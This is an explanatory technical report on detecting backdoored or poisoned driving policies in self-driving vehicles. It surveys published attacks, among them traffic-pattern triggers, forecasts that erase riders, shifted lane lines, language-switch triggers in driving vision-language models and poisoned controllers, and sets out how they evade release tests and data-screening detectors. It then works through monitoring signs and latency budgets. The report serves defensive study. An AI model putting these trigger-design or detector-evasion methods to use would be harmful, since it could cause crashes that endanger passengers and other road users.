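# Detecting and countering poisoned driving policies in vehicles on the road

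## What a poisoned driving policy is and when it can be caught

A self-driving vehicle repeats a short cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and other sensors record the surroundings, a computer chooses what to do, and the steering, motor and brakes do it. The vehicle's movement then changes what the sensors record in the next cycle. Engineers used to write much of the decision step by hand, but in many newer designs a neural network performs it after learning from large amounts of recorded or simulated driving. This learned function, called the vehicle's control policy, turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a path to follow.

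Poisoning means corrupting a control policy by tampering with its training data, rewards, weights (the numbers that store what the network has learned) or updates. A poisoned policy may simply drive badly. A more dangerous one contains a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition, the trigger, occurs. The trigger might be a sticker on a road sign, or a certain combination of speeds and distances among nearby cars. When it occurs, a vehicle that had been driving as its makers intended might accelerate towards a car it should be braking for.

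### How a policy learns to drive

Most policies learn by imitation, reinforcement, or a mixture of the two. In imitation learning, engineers train the network on recordings of human driving until its output in each scene is close to what the driver did. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car that earns a positive reward for getting closer to its destination and a negative one for a collision. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … of the rewards from the present moment onward, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An attacker can corrupt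 the recordings that an imitation policy learns to copy, or the scoring rule that determines what a reinforcement-learning policy learns to pursue.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the change from pipelines, in which separate modules detect objects, predict their motion and plan a path, to end-to-end networks that map sensor data directly to actions. Vision-language-action models add a language model, so that the vehicle can take an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection" and explain its choices in words. Because such a model has to reason and act in real time, some designs split the work between a slow language model that reasons and a fast planner that produces the trajectory.

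These choices affect what a defender can see. Some policies output steering, throttle and brake values for the present instant. Others output waypoints, the positions the vehicle should reach over the next few moments, which a second program can examine before the vehicle gets there. Pipelines also expose intermediate results that end-to-end networks do not. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts modular systems, which confine risks to separate components, with vision-language models, which handle sensor data and control logic in a single internal representation.

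### Poisoning, tampered inputs and hacked software

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, for instance through a supplier. Evasion happens after training. The attacker alters an input so that a model nobody has corrupted produces the wrong output.

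A backdoor attack and an evasion attack can look identical on the road, since a sticker on a stop sign could belong to either. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) distinguishes evasion, which exploits a bug in a clean network, from a backdoor, which is a fault that the attacker put there. An evasion attacker has to find a pattern that happens to fool the network, but one who has planted a backdoor can choose any pattern, including an inconspicuous one. Restoring a clean copy of the policy removes a backdoor but doesn't fix the bugs that evasion exploits.

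Vision-language-action models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, a kind of input tampering in which a command gets around the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *State Backdoor* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from backdoors.

Hacking the vehicle's software bypasses the policy. According to the AI Incident Database's *Tesla Autopilot’s Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported both an attack of this kind, in which researchers controlled a Tesla remotely with a wireless gamepad, and an evasion attack, in which they deceived Autopilot with crafted inputs. Neither involved poisoning. Conventional security measures such as signed software and intrusion detection address remote-control attacks, but they are unlikely to detect a backdoored policy, which can arrive in a properly signed release and run exactly as built. Hacking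 and poisoning can overlap, since an intruder may break into a training server to poison the policies it produces.

### Why checks before release are not enough

Some poisoning is active all the time. When it degrades a model across the board, NIST calls it availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance measurements usually reveal it. In a vehicle, it would show up as worse driving on the test track. NIST separately lists targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a few chosen cases without adding any pattern to them. For a vehicle, such a case might be a single junction. A monitor (a component that runs beside the policy and scores how suspicious it looks) would then face much the same problem as with a backdoor triggered by a place.

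Backdoored networks are designed to pass release tests. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who holds back a validation set of examples the supplier never sees and accepts the network only if its accuracy on that set reaches some level *a*\*. The attacker tries to deliver a network that reaches this level and behaves differently from an honestly trained one only on inputs with a secret property. If no example in the validation set has that property, the test never triggers the backdoor.

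More testing helps only slowly when the trigger is rare, and the attacker decides how rare it is. If it turns up by chance in one test scene in a million, a test of 10,000 independent scenes has about a 1% chance of including it at all, and a single failure among them would hardly change the average score.

Gu and colleagues backdoored a classifier of US street signs. Using triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, they produced networks that recognised the trigger reliably and lost less than 1% accuracy on clean images. They then retrained a backdoored network to read Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived, and the new network's accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was in view. A manufacturer that adapts a pre-trained network therefore cannot count on its own training to remove a backdoor. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports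 that standard evaluation can also overlook a hidden vulnerability in imitation-learning policies.

Engineers can also inspect the network and its training data. NIST describes methods that try to reconstruct the trigger, look for outliers among the training examples, or train a second network to recognise backdoored ones. Most of these methods were built for image classifiers and fixed visual patterns, and data cleaning works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data. NIST also cites a result that defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data unless they assume something about the attack. For example, a driving policy is supposed to react sharply to a small red octagon, and reacting sharply to a small yellow square is the same kind of computation. Inspection before release is still worthwhile because it removes the cruder attacks, but some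 backdoors will get past it.

### From spam filters to stop-and-go traffic

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Both attacks degraded the whole model. According to NIST, *BadNets* was the first backdoor poisoning attack, and its example was a self-driving car that runs a stop sign. Later backdoor attacks targeted reinforcement learning, at first in agents that play video games, with patterns on the game screen as triggers.

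Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to vehicle control in *Stop-and-Go*. They studied the stop-and-go wave, a jam that can form without an accident or bottleneck when small differences in speed grow from car to car until some cars halt. Earlier research had shown that one automated vehicle can smooth out these waves if it drives suitably. Wang and colleagues reproduced that result in the SUMO traffic simulator with 21 vehicles on a 230-metre ring road. One vehicle followed a reinforcement-learning policy, which removed the waves in about 50 seconds.

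They then retrained the policy on a mixture of genuine and poisoned samples. The triggers were combinations of the vehicle's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. One backdoor brought the waves back, and another caused a rear-end crash. In the run they describe, the vehicle was travelling at about 4 metres per second, just over 2 metres behind a slower car, when the poisoned policy made it accelerate. The vehicle hit the car a second later. In the same situation, the clean policy braked at almost 3 metres per second squared. The crash attack worked in all 20 randomised runs.

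Without the trigger, the two policies performed almost identically, with average cumulative rewards of 468.2 for the backdoored policy and 469.2 for the clean one. Wang and colleagues applied two standard tests for poisoned data to 80,000 genuine samples and 800 poisoned ones. They used spectral signatures to find samples that stand apart in the network's internal representation, and activation clustering to see whether the network's internal activity splits the samples into two groups. Neither test separated the poisoned samples from the genuine ones. The score for how cleanly the data split in two was 0.75 with the poisoned samples and 0.74 without them.

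The experiment is narrow. The cars move at little more than jogging pace, the policy on the single-lane ring observes only its own car and the one in front, and the reward comparison averages three simulated drives. Both detection tests were developed for classifiers, so their failure here is weak evidence about methods designed for driving. Two findings still apply to the general problem. A trigger can consist of normal traffic, with no strange object for a camera to detect. Also, the hidden behaviour was to accelerate towards a slower car 2 metres away, which no sound policy would do. A monitor could detect that without knowing anything about the trigger.

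Since 2020, researchers have put backdoors into driving policies and into the lane detection and lidar object detection that feed them. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) covers agents that learn from recorded driving and triggers that involve several vehicles. *State Backdoor* covers vision-language-action models and places the trigger in the system's own state. *BADControl* (2026) covers the low-level controller beneath the policy, where poisoned operating data can plant a weakness that a particular driving manoeuvre sets off.

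### Whether it has happened on the road

As of October 2026, three web searches had found no confirmed case of a poisoned policy in a deployed vehicle. The first returned only research demonstrations, fictional exercises and risk reports. The other two targeted collections of AI incidents, and the closest match was the Autopilot research, which the AI Incident Database has since downgraded from an incident to an issue. The searches did not cover news archives.

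Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory in other fields. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, web-scale datasets and the Pravda network among prominent real-world cases. For vehicles, the trade press still treats poisoning as a possibility. Techtime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation*, for example, relays an automotive report on what attackers may attempt.

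The absence of cases is weak evidence of safety. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) found few public reports of AI security incidents of any kind and assembled only 32. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) describes shared reporting practices as still emerging. A crash caused by a backdoor would also be easy to misread. Wang and colleagues point out that in many countries the car behind is always at fault in a rear-end collision, so investigators might have little reason to look beyond a planning error.

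### Two meanings of real-time detection

Real-time detection can mean noticing corruption as it enters a policy that is still learning. An operator that keeps retraining its policy on fleet data, or that combines updates computed on the vehicles, may take in data or updates from an attacker. The operator has until the next training run or release to catch them. Screening can run on large computers away from the road, and engineers can hold back a suspicious batch without putting a passenger at risk. Monitors that learn need the same protection. NIST describes industrial plants where operators retrain attack detectors on operating data to keep up with gradual changes in the machinery; an attacker who feeds in corrupted signals during that retraining can make a later attack look normal.

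The phrase can also mean noticing an activation event, the moment on the road when a trigger is present and the backdoor changes what the policy does. The policy may have been corrupted years earlier, so there may be no bad data arriving and no changes to the weights left to screen. Detection then has to rely on the scene, the network's internal activity and the vehicle's next actions. The time from the activation event to the alarm is the detection delay. It has to end before the recovery deadline, the last moment at which a correction can still prevent the harm. In the crash that Wang and colleagues reported, the impact came about a second after the trigger.

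Keeping corruption out involves screening updates and repairing the fleet. Catching an activation event involves working out how much time is available, monitoring the network's inputs and internal activity, checking its plans, setting the alarm threshold and bringing the vehicle to safety. Both tasks depend on choosing which attacks to cover and including those attacks in tests. The tasks also support each other, because an alarm on the road gives engineers a reason to re-examine the data and updates that produced the policy.

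## Which attacks a detector has to catch

Engineers have to decide which attacks a monitor should catch before they can build it, because detection depends on assumptions about the attack. They write these assumptions down in a threat specification. For each attack, it describes who can tamper with what, what the trigger looks like, how the vehicle responds to the trigger, and what an onboard monitor could observe.

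### What a threat specification contains

In the ring-road crash that Wang and colleagues produced, the attacker can add training samples, the trigger is a combination of speeds and a gap, and the vehicle accelerates into the car ahead. A monitor could observe the gap, the closing speed and the commanded acceleration.

The attacker's access determines where evidence of tampering might remain. A dishonest annotator leaves altered labels in a dataset that the manufacturer holds. A supplier that trains the whole network may deliver only the weights, so the manufacturer has no poisoned examples to find. In shared learning, where many vehicles compute updates to a common policy, the evidence is in the updates.

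The specification should cover who can produce the trigger on the road, how often it occurs by chance, and how closely a scene has to match it. A trigger that only the attacker can produce may stay hidden for years, while one that also arises in ordinary traffic will eventually set off the backdoor somewhere in the fleet. Some triggers look just like ordinary data and need a monitor designed for them.

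Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, give a compact definition of the attacker's goal. The policy receives a camera image *x* and a set of other sensor readings *s*. *T*(*x*) is the same image with the trigger in it. The backdoored policy π_b then meets two conditions:

- π_b(*x*, *s*) ≈ π_clean(*x*, *s*)
- π_b(*T*(*x*), *s*) ≈ *a*_target

The first condition lets a backdoored policy pass release tests. The second makes it output the attacker's chosen action, *a*_target, when the trigger is present. The readings in *s* are the same in both lines because this attacker cannot reach the other sensors, so a monitor can use them as evidence.

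The specification also has to define a successful attack. Depending on the study, success means that the vehicle fails to reach its destination, that it plans to continue where it should yield, that a robot performs a chosen manoeuvre, or that a language model produces chosen text. Success rates based on different definitions aren't comparable.

### Other cars as the trigger

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* uses the movement of nearby traffic as the trigger. In the simplest version, two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side. The other versions combine an overtaking car with one that passes on the other side or brakes suddenly. The trigger makes the victim turn sharply left or brake hard. The attacker's cars avoid collisions and obviously aggressive driving, so a bystander would notice little unusual.

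The researchers tested the attack in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on policies trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded drives without trying new actions. They poisoned 10% of the training data. On the easy map, a clean policy completed every test drive with an average reward of 388. Without the trigger, the backdoored policies also completed every drive, with average rewards between 360 and 385. When the two cars passed together, the average reward fell to 8 and every drive failed. Every drive also failed with the trigger that combined passing with overtaking, and 90% failed with the trigger that involved a braking car. Each figure averages 100 drives.

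The failure rate varied with the learning method. BCQ, an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, failed in 69% of triggered drives on the easy map. Another method trains only on recordings with a low safety cost. The poisoned recordings also had low costs, so they passed the filter, and the resulting policy failed in 92% of triggered drives. It drove poorly even without the trigger, failing in 35% of drives.

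A backdoor can be trained to ignore traffic that only resembles its trigger. At first, the poisoned policy also reacted when only one car passed, which would have exposed it. The researchers added recordings of similar traffic in which the victim drove correctly. For the two-car trigger on the easy map, this cut failures in such traffic from 100% to zero. A test team that recreates the trigger only approximately may therefore see nothing wrong. The researchers also tried to tie the backdoor to cars passing at 60, but it still activated at speeds from 25 to 80 miles per hour.

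They also searched recordings of real traffic from 2005 and 2006 to see how often the triggers occur by chance. Two cars passing together made up 0.13% of all passing events, and the other patterns were rarer still. The researchers call this uncommon, but a vehicle that other cars pass 50 times a day would encounter the trigger about once every 15 days, and a fleet of 100 such vehicles would encounter it six or seven times a day. These figures are rough, because the search used simple rules about distance and timing, and some of the matches might not activate the backdoor. Extended road testing would still have a fair chance of exposing this trigger, though an attacker could choose a rarer one.

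Existing backdoor defences for reinforcement learning look for fixed visual patterns, so the researchers tried two defences that act during training. Trajectory smoothing averages each recorded action with its neighbours in time, which makes sudden manoeuvres in the data less abrupt before the policy learns from them. It cut the failure rate for sudden braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, depending on the map, but the rate for the sudden left turn stayed at 100%. The researchers suggest that smoothing cannot disrupt the more intricate coordination of speed and steering that turning requires. A simpler possible explanation is that a car can still finish its journey if it brakes more gently, but a gentler left turn still takes it off the road.

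The other defence, DP-SGD, limits how far any one training example can change the network and adds random noise to the changes. It left failures at 100% for both manoeuvres. The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned examples do not produce unusually large changes, so the limit has little effect on them. They tested only one setting of the limit and the noise. A stricter setting might work better, but it would probably make ordinary driving somewhat worse.

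The clearest sign for a monitor on the road is the victim vehicle turning or braking for no reason visible in the scene. No strange object appears, and every car nearby behaves plausibly.

### Corrupted forecasts and lane lines

An attacker can also corrupt the information a policy uses to plan. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) targets a video world model, a network that predicts the next few camera frames from the last few. A separate action module plans waypoints using the world model's internal representation of the future. If a rider is missing from that representation, the action module may plan a path through where the rider will be.

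Each poisoned video clip shows a delivery rider in yellow approaching over four frames. The rider is absent from the next four frames, which the world model learns to predict. Those later frames and the recorded driving actions are all genuine, so an engineer who checks only the action labels will find nothing to correct.

With 5% of the training windows poisoned, the world model removed the rider from its forecast in 92.5% of triggered tests. In 86.2%, the action module also planned to continue where it should have yielded. That figure was 12.5% for a clean model and 70.0% when 2.5% of the windows were poisoned. When the rider appeared in only some of the four input frames, the 5% attack succeeded in 64.8% of tests.

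Standard quality measures did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned model's video scored slightly better than the clean model's on a common measure of realism, and its planned paths on ordinary scenes were slightly more accurate. But objects similar to the trigger also caused the full failure, a rider in blue in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. A test team that didn't know yellow riders were the trigger might therefore still notice that too many cyclists were disappearing from the forecasts.

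Shuai and colleagues scored planned paths on recorded clips. They did not measure collisions in a closed-loop test, where the vehicle's actions would change what it saw next. They used one trigger and one open-source system. The size of the test set is unclear because the appendix lists 28 triggered validation windows for the 5% setting, but the reported percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 28.

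A monitor can check for this attack because the rider is still on the road and in the camera image. It can compare each forecast with the frame the camera later records for that moment, or look for objects that a separate detector finds but the forecast omits. However, the clean model also lost the rider in 18.8% of tests, so a simple comparison would raise false alarms.

Lane detection is open to similar corruption. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors that shift every lane line sideways by a fixed amount, erase the lines, or rotate them from some point onwards. The trigger might be a distinctively shaped traffic cone or a patch of mud of a certain colour. The method uses an image generator to blend triggers into road scenes. In attacks on four lane-detection models, its success rate was 10.87% higher on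 average than that of earlier methods.

If the lane detector reports the wrong lane position, a planner that works correctly can still steer the vehicle out of its lane. A monitor that checks only whether the vehicle follows its planned path would miss this error. To catch it, the monitor needs an independent source for the position of the road, such as a map, the tracks of other vehicles, or the lane lines detected a moment earlier. A detected line that jumps sideways between two frames is suspicious, although worn paint and roadworks can also cause such jumps.

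### Backdoors confined to one component

Some networks change their structure while they run. A SuperNet contains many smaller subnetworks that share weights, and the system switches between them as conditions change, for example to give up some accuracy for a faster answer. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli et al., 2025) shows how an attacker can confine a backdoor to chosen subnetworks, so that it stays dormant in billions of others. The attacker can also tie the backdoor to particular operating conditions, such as a range of vehicle speeds or a type of weather.

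According to Georgia Tech, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when activated, and checking a network for such a backdoor would take 66 times more computing power and time. The researchers consider that infeasible. Whether a manufacturer could do it depends on how much computing power and time a single check takes. A manufacturer could also reduce the work by allowing only a few subnetworks in the vehicle and testing each one.

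The threat specification also has to cover triggers that include the system's own configuration, as in Oygenblik and colleagues' attack. The vehicle has to log which subnetwork was running as well as the camera images, so that engineers can reproduce an activation. They could then look for faults across the fleet that cluster in one subnetwork.

Conventional controllers are vulnerable as well. *BADControl* tests a backdoor in two standard designs that contain no neural network, PID and LQR. A PID controller corrects an error according to its current size, accumulated total and rate of change. An LQR controller uses a model of the vehicle to balance the size of the error against the effort of correcting it. In adaptive cruise control, the backdoor caused a crash in every case. In lane keeping, it steered the vehicle 62% into the opposing lane. Without the backdoor, there were no crashes and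 the vehicle did not enter the opposing lane.

An existing tool that searches automated vehicles for failures found a single crash. The researchers propose two defences that limit how strongly a controller can amplify a trigger signal. Their results matter for choosing a fallback controller, the separate controller that takes over when the policy is no longer trusted. If engineers tuned it on poisoned operating data, it could fail when the vehicle depends on it.

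### Printed patches, graffiti and a change of language

Most demonstrations of backdoors in reinforcement learning have used simulators, where the attacker controls everything the policy observes. Huang and colleagues tested a backdoor on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Their trigger was a printed patch on the floor, and they left the lidar readings untouched. The backdoored robot turned left or right, stopped, or drove straight at an obstacle.

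The attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials with the patch. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. Raising the share of poisoned training steps from 5% to 15% increased attack success to 89.4%, but it also made the backdoor easier to notice, because success without the patch fell to 81.6%.

Older attacks did much worse on the same robot, with success rates between 21.3% and 57.0%. *SleeperNets* (2024) had the lowest rate, although it had worked in the video game Breakout with a poisoning rate of only 0.001%. A fixed trigger became unreliable when the lidar readings around it changed from one trial to the next. Huang and colleagues ran the older attacks to compare them with their own method, so they had some stake in the result. The size of the gap still suggests that success rates in games are a poor guide to success on physical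 vehicles.

When the policy drove the robot straight at an obstacle, the lidar input it received was genuine and showed the obstacle. A separate check on the same readings could have stopped the robot.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* targets two versions of DriveVLM, a vision-language model that answers questions about driving scenes. The trigger combines graffiti on a wall in the camera image with a question in a different language, such as Chinese instead of English. The attack succeeds when the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

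Averaged over three poisoning levels, the combined trigger worked in 86.67% of cases on the smaller model and 90% on the larger one. Most of this effect came from the change of language, which alone worked in 85% and 95% of cases, while graffiti alone worked in 30% and 11.67%. Every success rate at a single poisoning level is a multiple of 5%, so the researchers probably used only about 20 triggered test cases.

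The attack is less alarming for road traffic than the paper's title implies. A stranger can paint a wall, but the stronger part of the trigger is the language of the question, which an attacker would also need to control. A passenger could supply that part by accident. The model also did not control a vehicle in these tests, so the results do not show how often a bad answer would lead to a bad manoeuvre.

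Ordinary performance did not clearly reveal the poisoning here either. With 10% poisoning, the smaller model's score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 62.0 to 65.5, but another overlap score fell from 72.0 to 70.1. A monitor could instead record the language of each request, repeat it in the usual language and compare the answers.

### How realistic the attacks are

The trajectory attack assumes a malicious annotation company. Outside annotation is common. The nuScenes and PandaSet driving datasets credit Scale AI for labelling, and BDD100K used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. But the attacker in the experiment also adds recordings of specially arranged traffic and changes the victim's recorded actions and rewards, which an ordinary annotation contract would not necessarily allow.

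Shuai and colleagues assume an attacker with less access, who contributes video clips to the data that a developer uses to adapt a world model but has no access to the action labels or the software in the vehicle. Liao and colleagues assume access to the original training set and knowledge of the lane-detection model. For the robot attack, Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data, but their procedure also adds a training step that pushes the policy towards the attacker's chosen action, which someone who could only edit data would not be able to do.

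The poisoned shares are also large for a commercial dataset. For example, 10% of 10,000 hours of driving is 1,000 hours. But a threat specification should not treat 10% as a minimum, since 2.5% was enough for a strong effect in the world model and far less was enough in a video game.

Simplified inputs make some of the attacks easier than they would be on the road. The MetaDrive policies receive 259 numbers that describe the vehicle's state, its route and the distances to nearby objects. They do not have to recognise cars in raw camera or lidar data, so a passing car looks much the same each time. The researchers simulated fog by deleting 5% of the lidar values, and the two-car trigger still caused failures in 89% of drives on the medium map. Real sensors also miss objects, report them late and confuse them with one another. The researchers did not test a physical vehicle.

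The TurtleBot3 results come from a physical robot, but it moves at no more than 0.22 metres per second, indoors, among stationary obstacles. Its policy works from camera images only 84 pixels wide. The experiment shows that a backdoor can still work after the policy is moved from a simulator to a real camera and motors, but it provides little evidence about how a backdoor would behave in a car at motorway speed.

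Research policies may also differ from commercial driving systems in important ways. The trajectory study used learned policies that directly controlled steering and throttle, and left systems with separate planning modules for future work. Shuai and colleagues used a single front camera. A commercial vehicle may have overlapping sensors and a separate program that rejects unsafe plans, either of which could stop some of these attacks. But it may also contain components from many suppliers, which gives an attacker more places to attack. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

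A manufacturer can reasonably discount the published success rates, but would be unwise to exclude a family of attacks because nobody has yet shown it on a car. The choice of attacks to cover should depend on who has access to the manufacturer's own data and training, and on how much harm the resulting behaviour could cause.

### Attack families by observable sign

Triggers are too varied to list in full, but many of them cause the same few kinds of dangerous behaviour. A threat specification based on those behaviours can cover triggers that nobody has thought of yet. The table lists signs a monitor could look for, which are inferred from what each attack does and not backed by measured detection rates.

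| Attack family | Example | Dangerous result | What a monitor could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of nearby traffic | *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* | Sudden left turn or braking | A manoeuvre with no cause in the scene | The traffic itself looks normal |
| Corrupted forecast | Shuai and colleagues | Vehicle continues towards a rider | An object in the current image that is missing from the forecast | Clean models also lose objects |
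| Corrupted lane detection | Liao and colleagues | Vehicle follows shifted, rotated or missing lines | Lines that jump between frames or disagree with a map | Worn paint and roadworks look similar |
| Printed patch | Huang and colleagues | Robot turns, stops or hits an obstacle | A command that conflicts with the lidar readings | An unexpected turn or stop may still be collision-free |
| Backdoor in one subnetwork | Oygenblik and colleagues | Attacker's behaviour in one configuration only | Faults that cluster in one subnetwork | Each subnetwork may run only rarely |
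| Change of language, with or without graffiti | *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* | Attacker's text in the model's answer | Different answers to the same question in two languages | Passengers change language for innocent reasons |
| Poisoned low-level controller | *BADControl* | Crash or drift into the opposing lane | Motion that departs from the path the policy requested | Wind, slopes and slippery roads also cause departures |

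## How much time the vehicle has

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the vehicle to recover. Engineers therefore need to know how much time the vehicle has in each dangerous situation, and how much of that time its sensors, computers and brakes use.

### The time budget

Let *T* be the time from the activation event to the recovery deadline. The vehicle can prevent the harm if

*t*_sense + *t*_infer + *t*_monitor + *t*_decide + *t*_act ≤ *T*

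The first three terms together make up the detection delay.

- *t*_sense runs from an event on the road to the arrival of usable data at the computer. It includes the wait for the next camera frame, the exposure and the transfer. Engineers can measure it by switching on a lamp in front of the camera and noting when the lit image arrives.
- *t*_infer is the time the policy takes to turn that data into a command or a path. Engineers should time it on the vehicle's own computer, with all the other software running.
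- *t*_monitor runs from the policy's output to the alarm. It covers the monitor's run time and any further frames it needs before its score crosses the threshold. Engineers can measure it by setting off known backdoors in tests.
- *t*_decide runs from the alarm to the first command from the fallback controller. The vehicle's logs record both moments.
- *t*_act runs from that command to the moment when the brakes or steering reach the required strength, which an accelerometer can record.

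A monitor that reads camera images directly can start before the policy has finished, so it doesn't have to wait for all of *t*_infer.

Published timings often cover only *t*_infer. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), which tests a model for drones, states that its benchmark leaves out camera exposure, data transfer and the response of the motors and airframe. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) timed a miniature car from image capture to motor command by comparing timestamps from three separate clocks. The median was 59.5 ms, of which the neural network took only 2.5 ms. Reading out the sensor and sending data over Wi-Fi took most of the rest. A full-size car wouldn't send its camera data over Wi-Fi, so the proportions will differ, but the same method can be used to time it.

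### Two worked examples

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian standing 30 m ahead, and a backdoor makes the policy carry on as if the road were clear. Braking at *a* = 6 m/s², the car needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 13.9²/12 = 16.1 m to stop. It covers the remaining 13.9 m in about 1.0 s, so everything before full braking has to happen within that time. If the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, 0.8 s remains for the other four terms.

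Small changes in the situation can greatly reduce the time available. The 1.0 s shrinks to 0.4 s either at 60 km/h or on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking. If the backdoor makes the car accelerate at 2 m/s² instead of holding its speed, about 0.7 s is left.

In the second example, a backdoor makes the car swerve with a sideways acceleration of *a* = 3 m/s², and the car has 0.9 m of clearance from traffic in the next lane. After a time *t*, the car has moved ½*at*² sideways and is moving sideways at a speed of *at*. Steering back equally hard takes another *t* to cancel that speed, during which the car moves a further ½*at*². The total is *at*², so the correction must take effect within √(0.9/3) ≈ 0.55 s. Steering back twice as hard would extend this only to 0.63 s.

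The steering takes 0.2 s to respond, which leaves about 0.35 s. A camera that records ten frames a second supplies three frames in that time, but the third may arrive only 0.05 s before the deadline. If the computer needs longer than that to process a frame, it can use only the first two.

The 0.35 s applies to a monitor that waits for the car to start turning. The steering would delay the attacker's command by 0.2 s too, so a monitor that reads the commands would have 0.2 s more.

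Both examples assume that the brakes and steering do nothing for 0.2 s and then work at full strength, whereas real ones respond gradually. They also assume a level road and a pedestrian who stands still. The second example assumes, in addition, that the steering can reverse instantly without making the car skid. Most of these simplifications are optimistic, so a real car would probably have less time.

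### How fast current driving systems are

The time budget depends mainly on the driving system's latency, which is the age of the sensor data behind each command. Latency can be longer than the cycle time, the interval between one command and the next. For example, a system that works on several frames at once can issue ten commands a second, each based on data half a second old.

*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system made of separate modules, took 522 ms on average to get from perception to a decision on a full-size vehicle, not counting sensor capture or the brakes. Passing messages between programs accounted for 369 ms of this. He and Shi project that their faster way of passing data would bring the average down to 290 ms, although they installed it in only one module on the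 vehicle. In the pedestrian example, 522 ms for the driving system and 0.2 s for the brakes would leave under 0.3 s for capturing the image, detecting the attack and deciding what to do.

Reported processing times for vision-language-action models vary much more. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports that its model takes 99 ms on a workstation graphics card, just inside the 100 ms it gives as the typical requirement. *FlashDrive* (2026), by Li, Liang and colleagues outside NVIDIA, reports measurements of about 704 ms for the same model and 717 ms for its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, apparently on the same type of card. It doesn't explain the gap. NVIDIA may have used optimised software that the public release lacks.

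Li and colleagues then cut Alpamayo 1.5's time to 151 ms on the workstation card. On the Jetson Thor, a smaller NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles, their version took 944 ms and the original 3,770 ms. Even 944 ms would use up nearly all of the second in the pedestrian example. In *Trailblazer-F* (2026), two other driving models took 1.7 and 5.1 s on an older Jetson computer mounted in a vehicle, or 0.9 and 3.7 s after optimisation.

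Some designs are faster because they run the part that chooses actions more often than the part that reasons. *AutoMoT* (2026) reports 117 ms for a full pass and 37 ms with this split, but doesn't name the graphics processor. The 37 ms figure should be used carefully in a time budget, because some of those actions rely on reasoning about an earlier frame. If a trigger corrupts that reasoning, the bad decision can persist until the reasoning part runs again.

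A monitor on a slow model has more time if it reads the output of an early stage. In the original Alpamayo 1.5, encoding the images takes 87 of the 717 ms, so a monitor that reads the encoder's output can start 630 ms before the path is ready. The lead is shorter when encoding takes up most of the total time. *MindDrive* (2025) reports that its model's image encoder takes about 400 of 540 ms, which leaves about 140 ms.

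Response times for brakes and steering are harder to find. He and Shi stopped timing at the decision, and most of the model developers timed only the computation. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) describes how to use synchronised hardware to measure the delay between a remote driver's command and the vehicle's response. A manufacturer could adapt the method to commands from the on-board computer. The examples assume a response time of 0.2 s. If the steering took 0.3 s, the time left in the swerve example would fall from 0.35 to 0.25 s.

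### Why the slowest cycles matter

An attack happens in one particular cycle, and the average is a poor guide to how long that cycle will take. For Autoware.Universe, He and Shi give a 99th percentile (the value that one cycle in a hundred exceeds) of 1,037 ms and a maximum of 1,418 ms. Both are sums of the figures for the four processing stages, as if every stage were slow in the same cycle, so the true 99th percentile is probably lower. The figures also contain at least one error, since the 99th percentile for the perception stage is higher than its maximum.

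A manufacturer still has to plan for several stages being slow at once, because a crowded street can give all of them more to process. With the monitor and the brake delay left out, the car in the pedestrian example stops almost 7 m short of the pedestrian if it reacts in the average 522 ms. If it takes 1,418 ms, it is only 10 m away when it starts to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h.

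The miniature car study calculated the total time for each frame separately, which avoids the problem of adding up percentiles. The slowest frame took 308 ms, five times the median, and the Wi-Fi link caused the worst delays. But the study had complete timings for only 528 frames, or about a minute of driving, so it would probably miss a delay that occurs once an hour.

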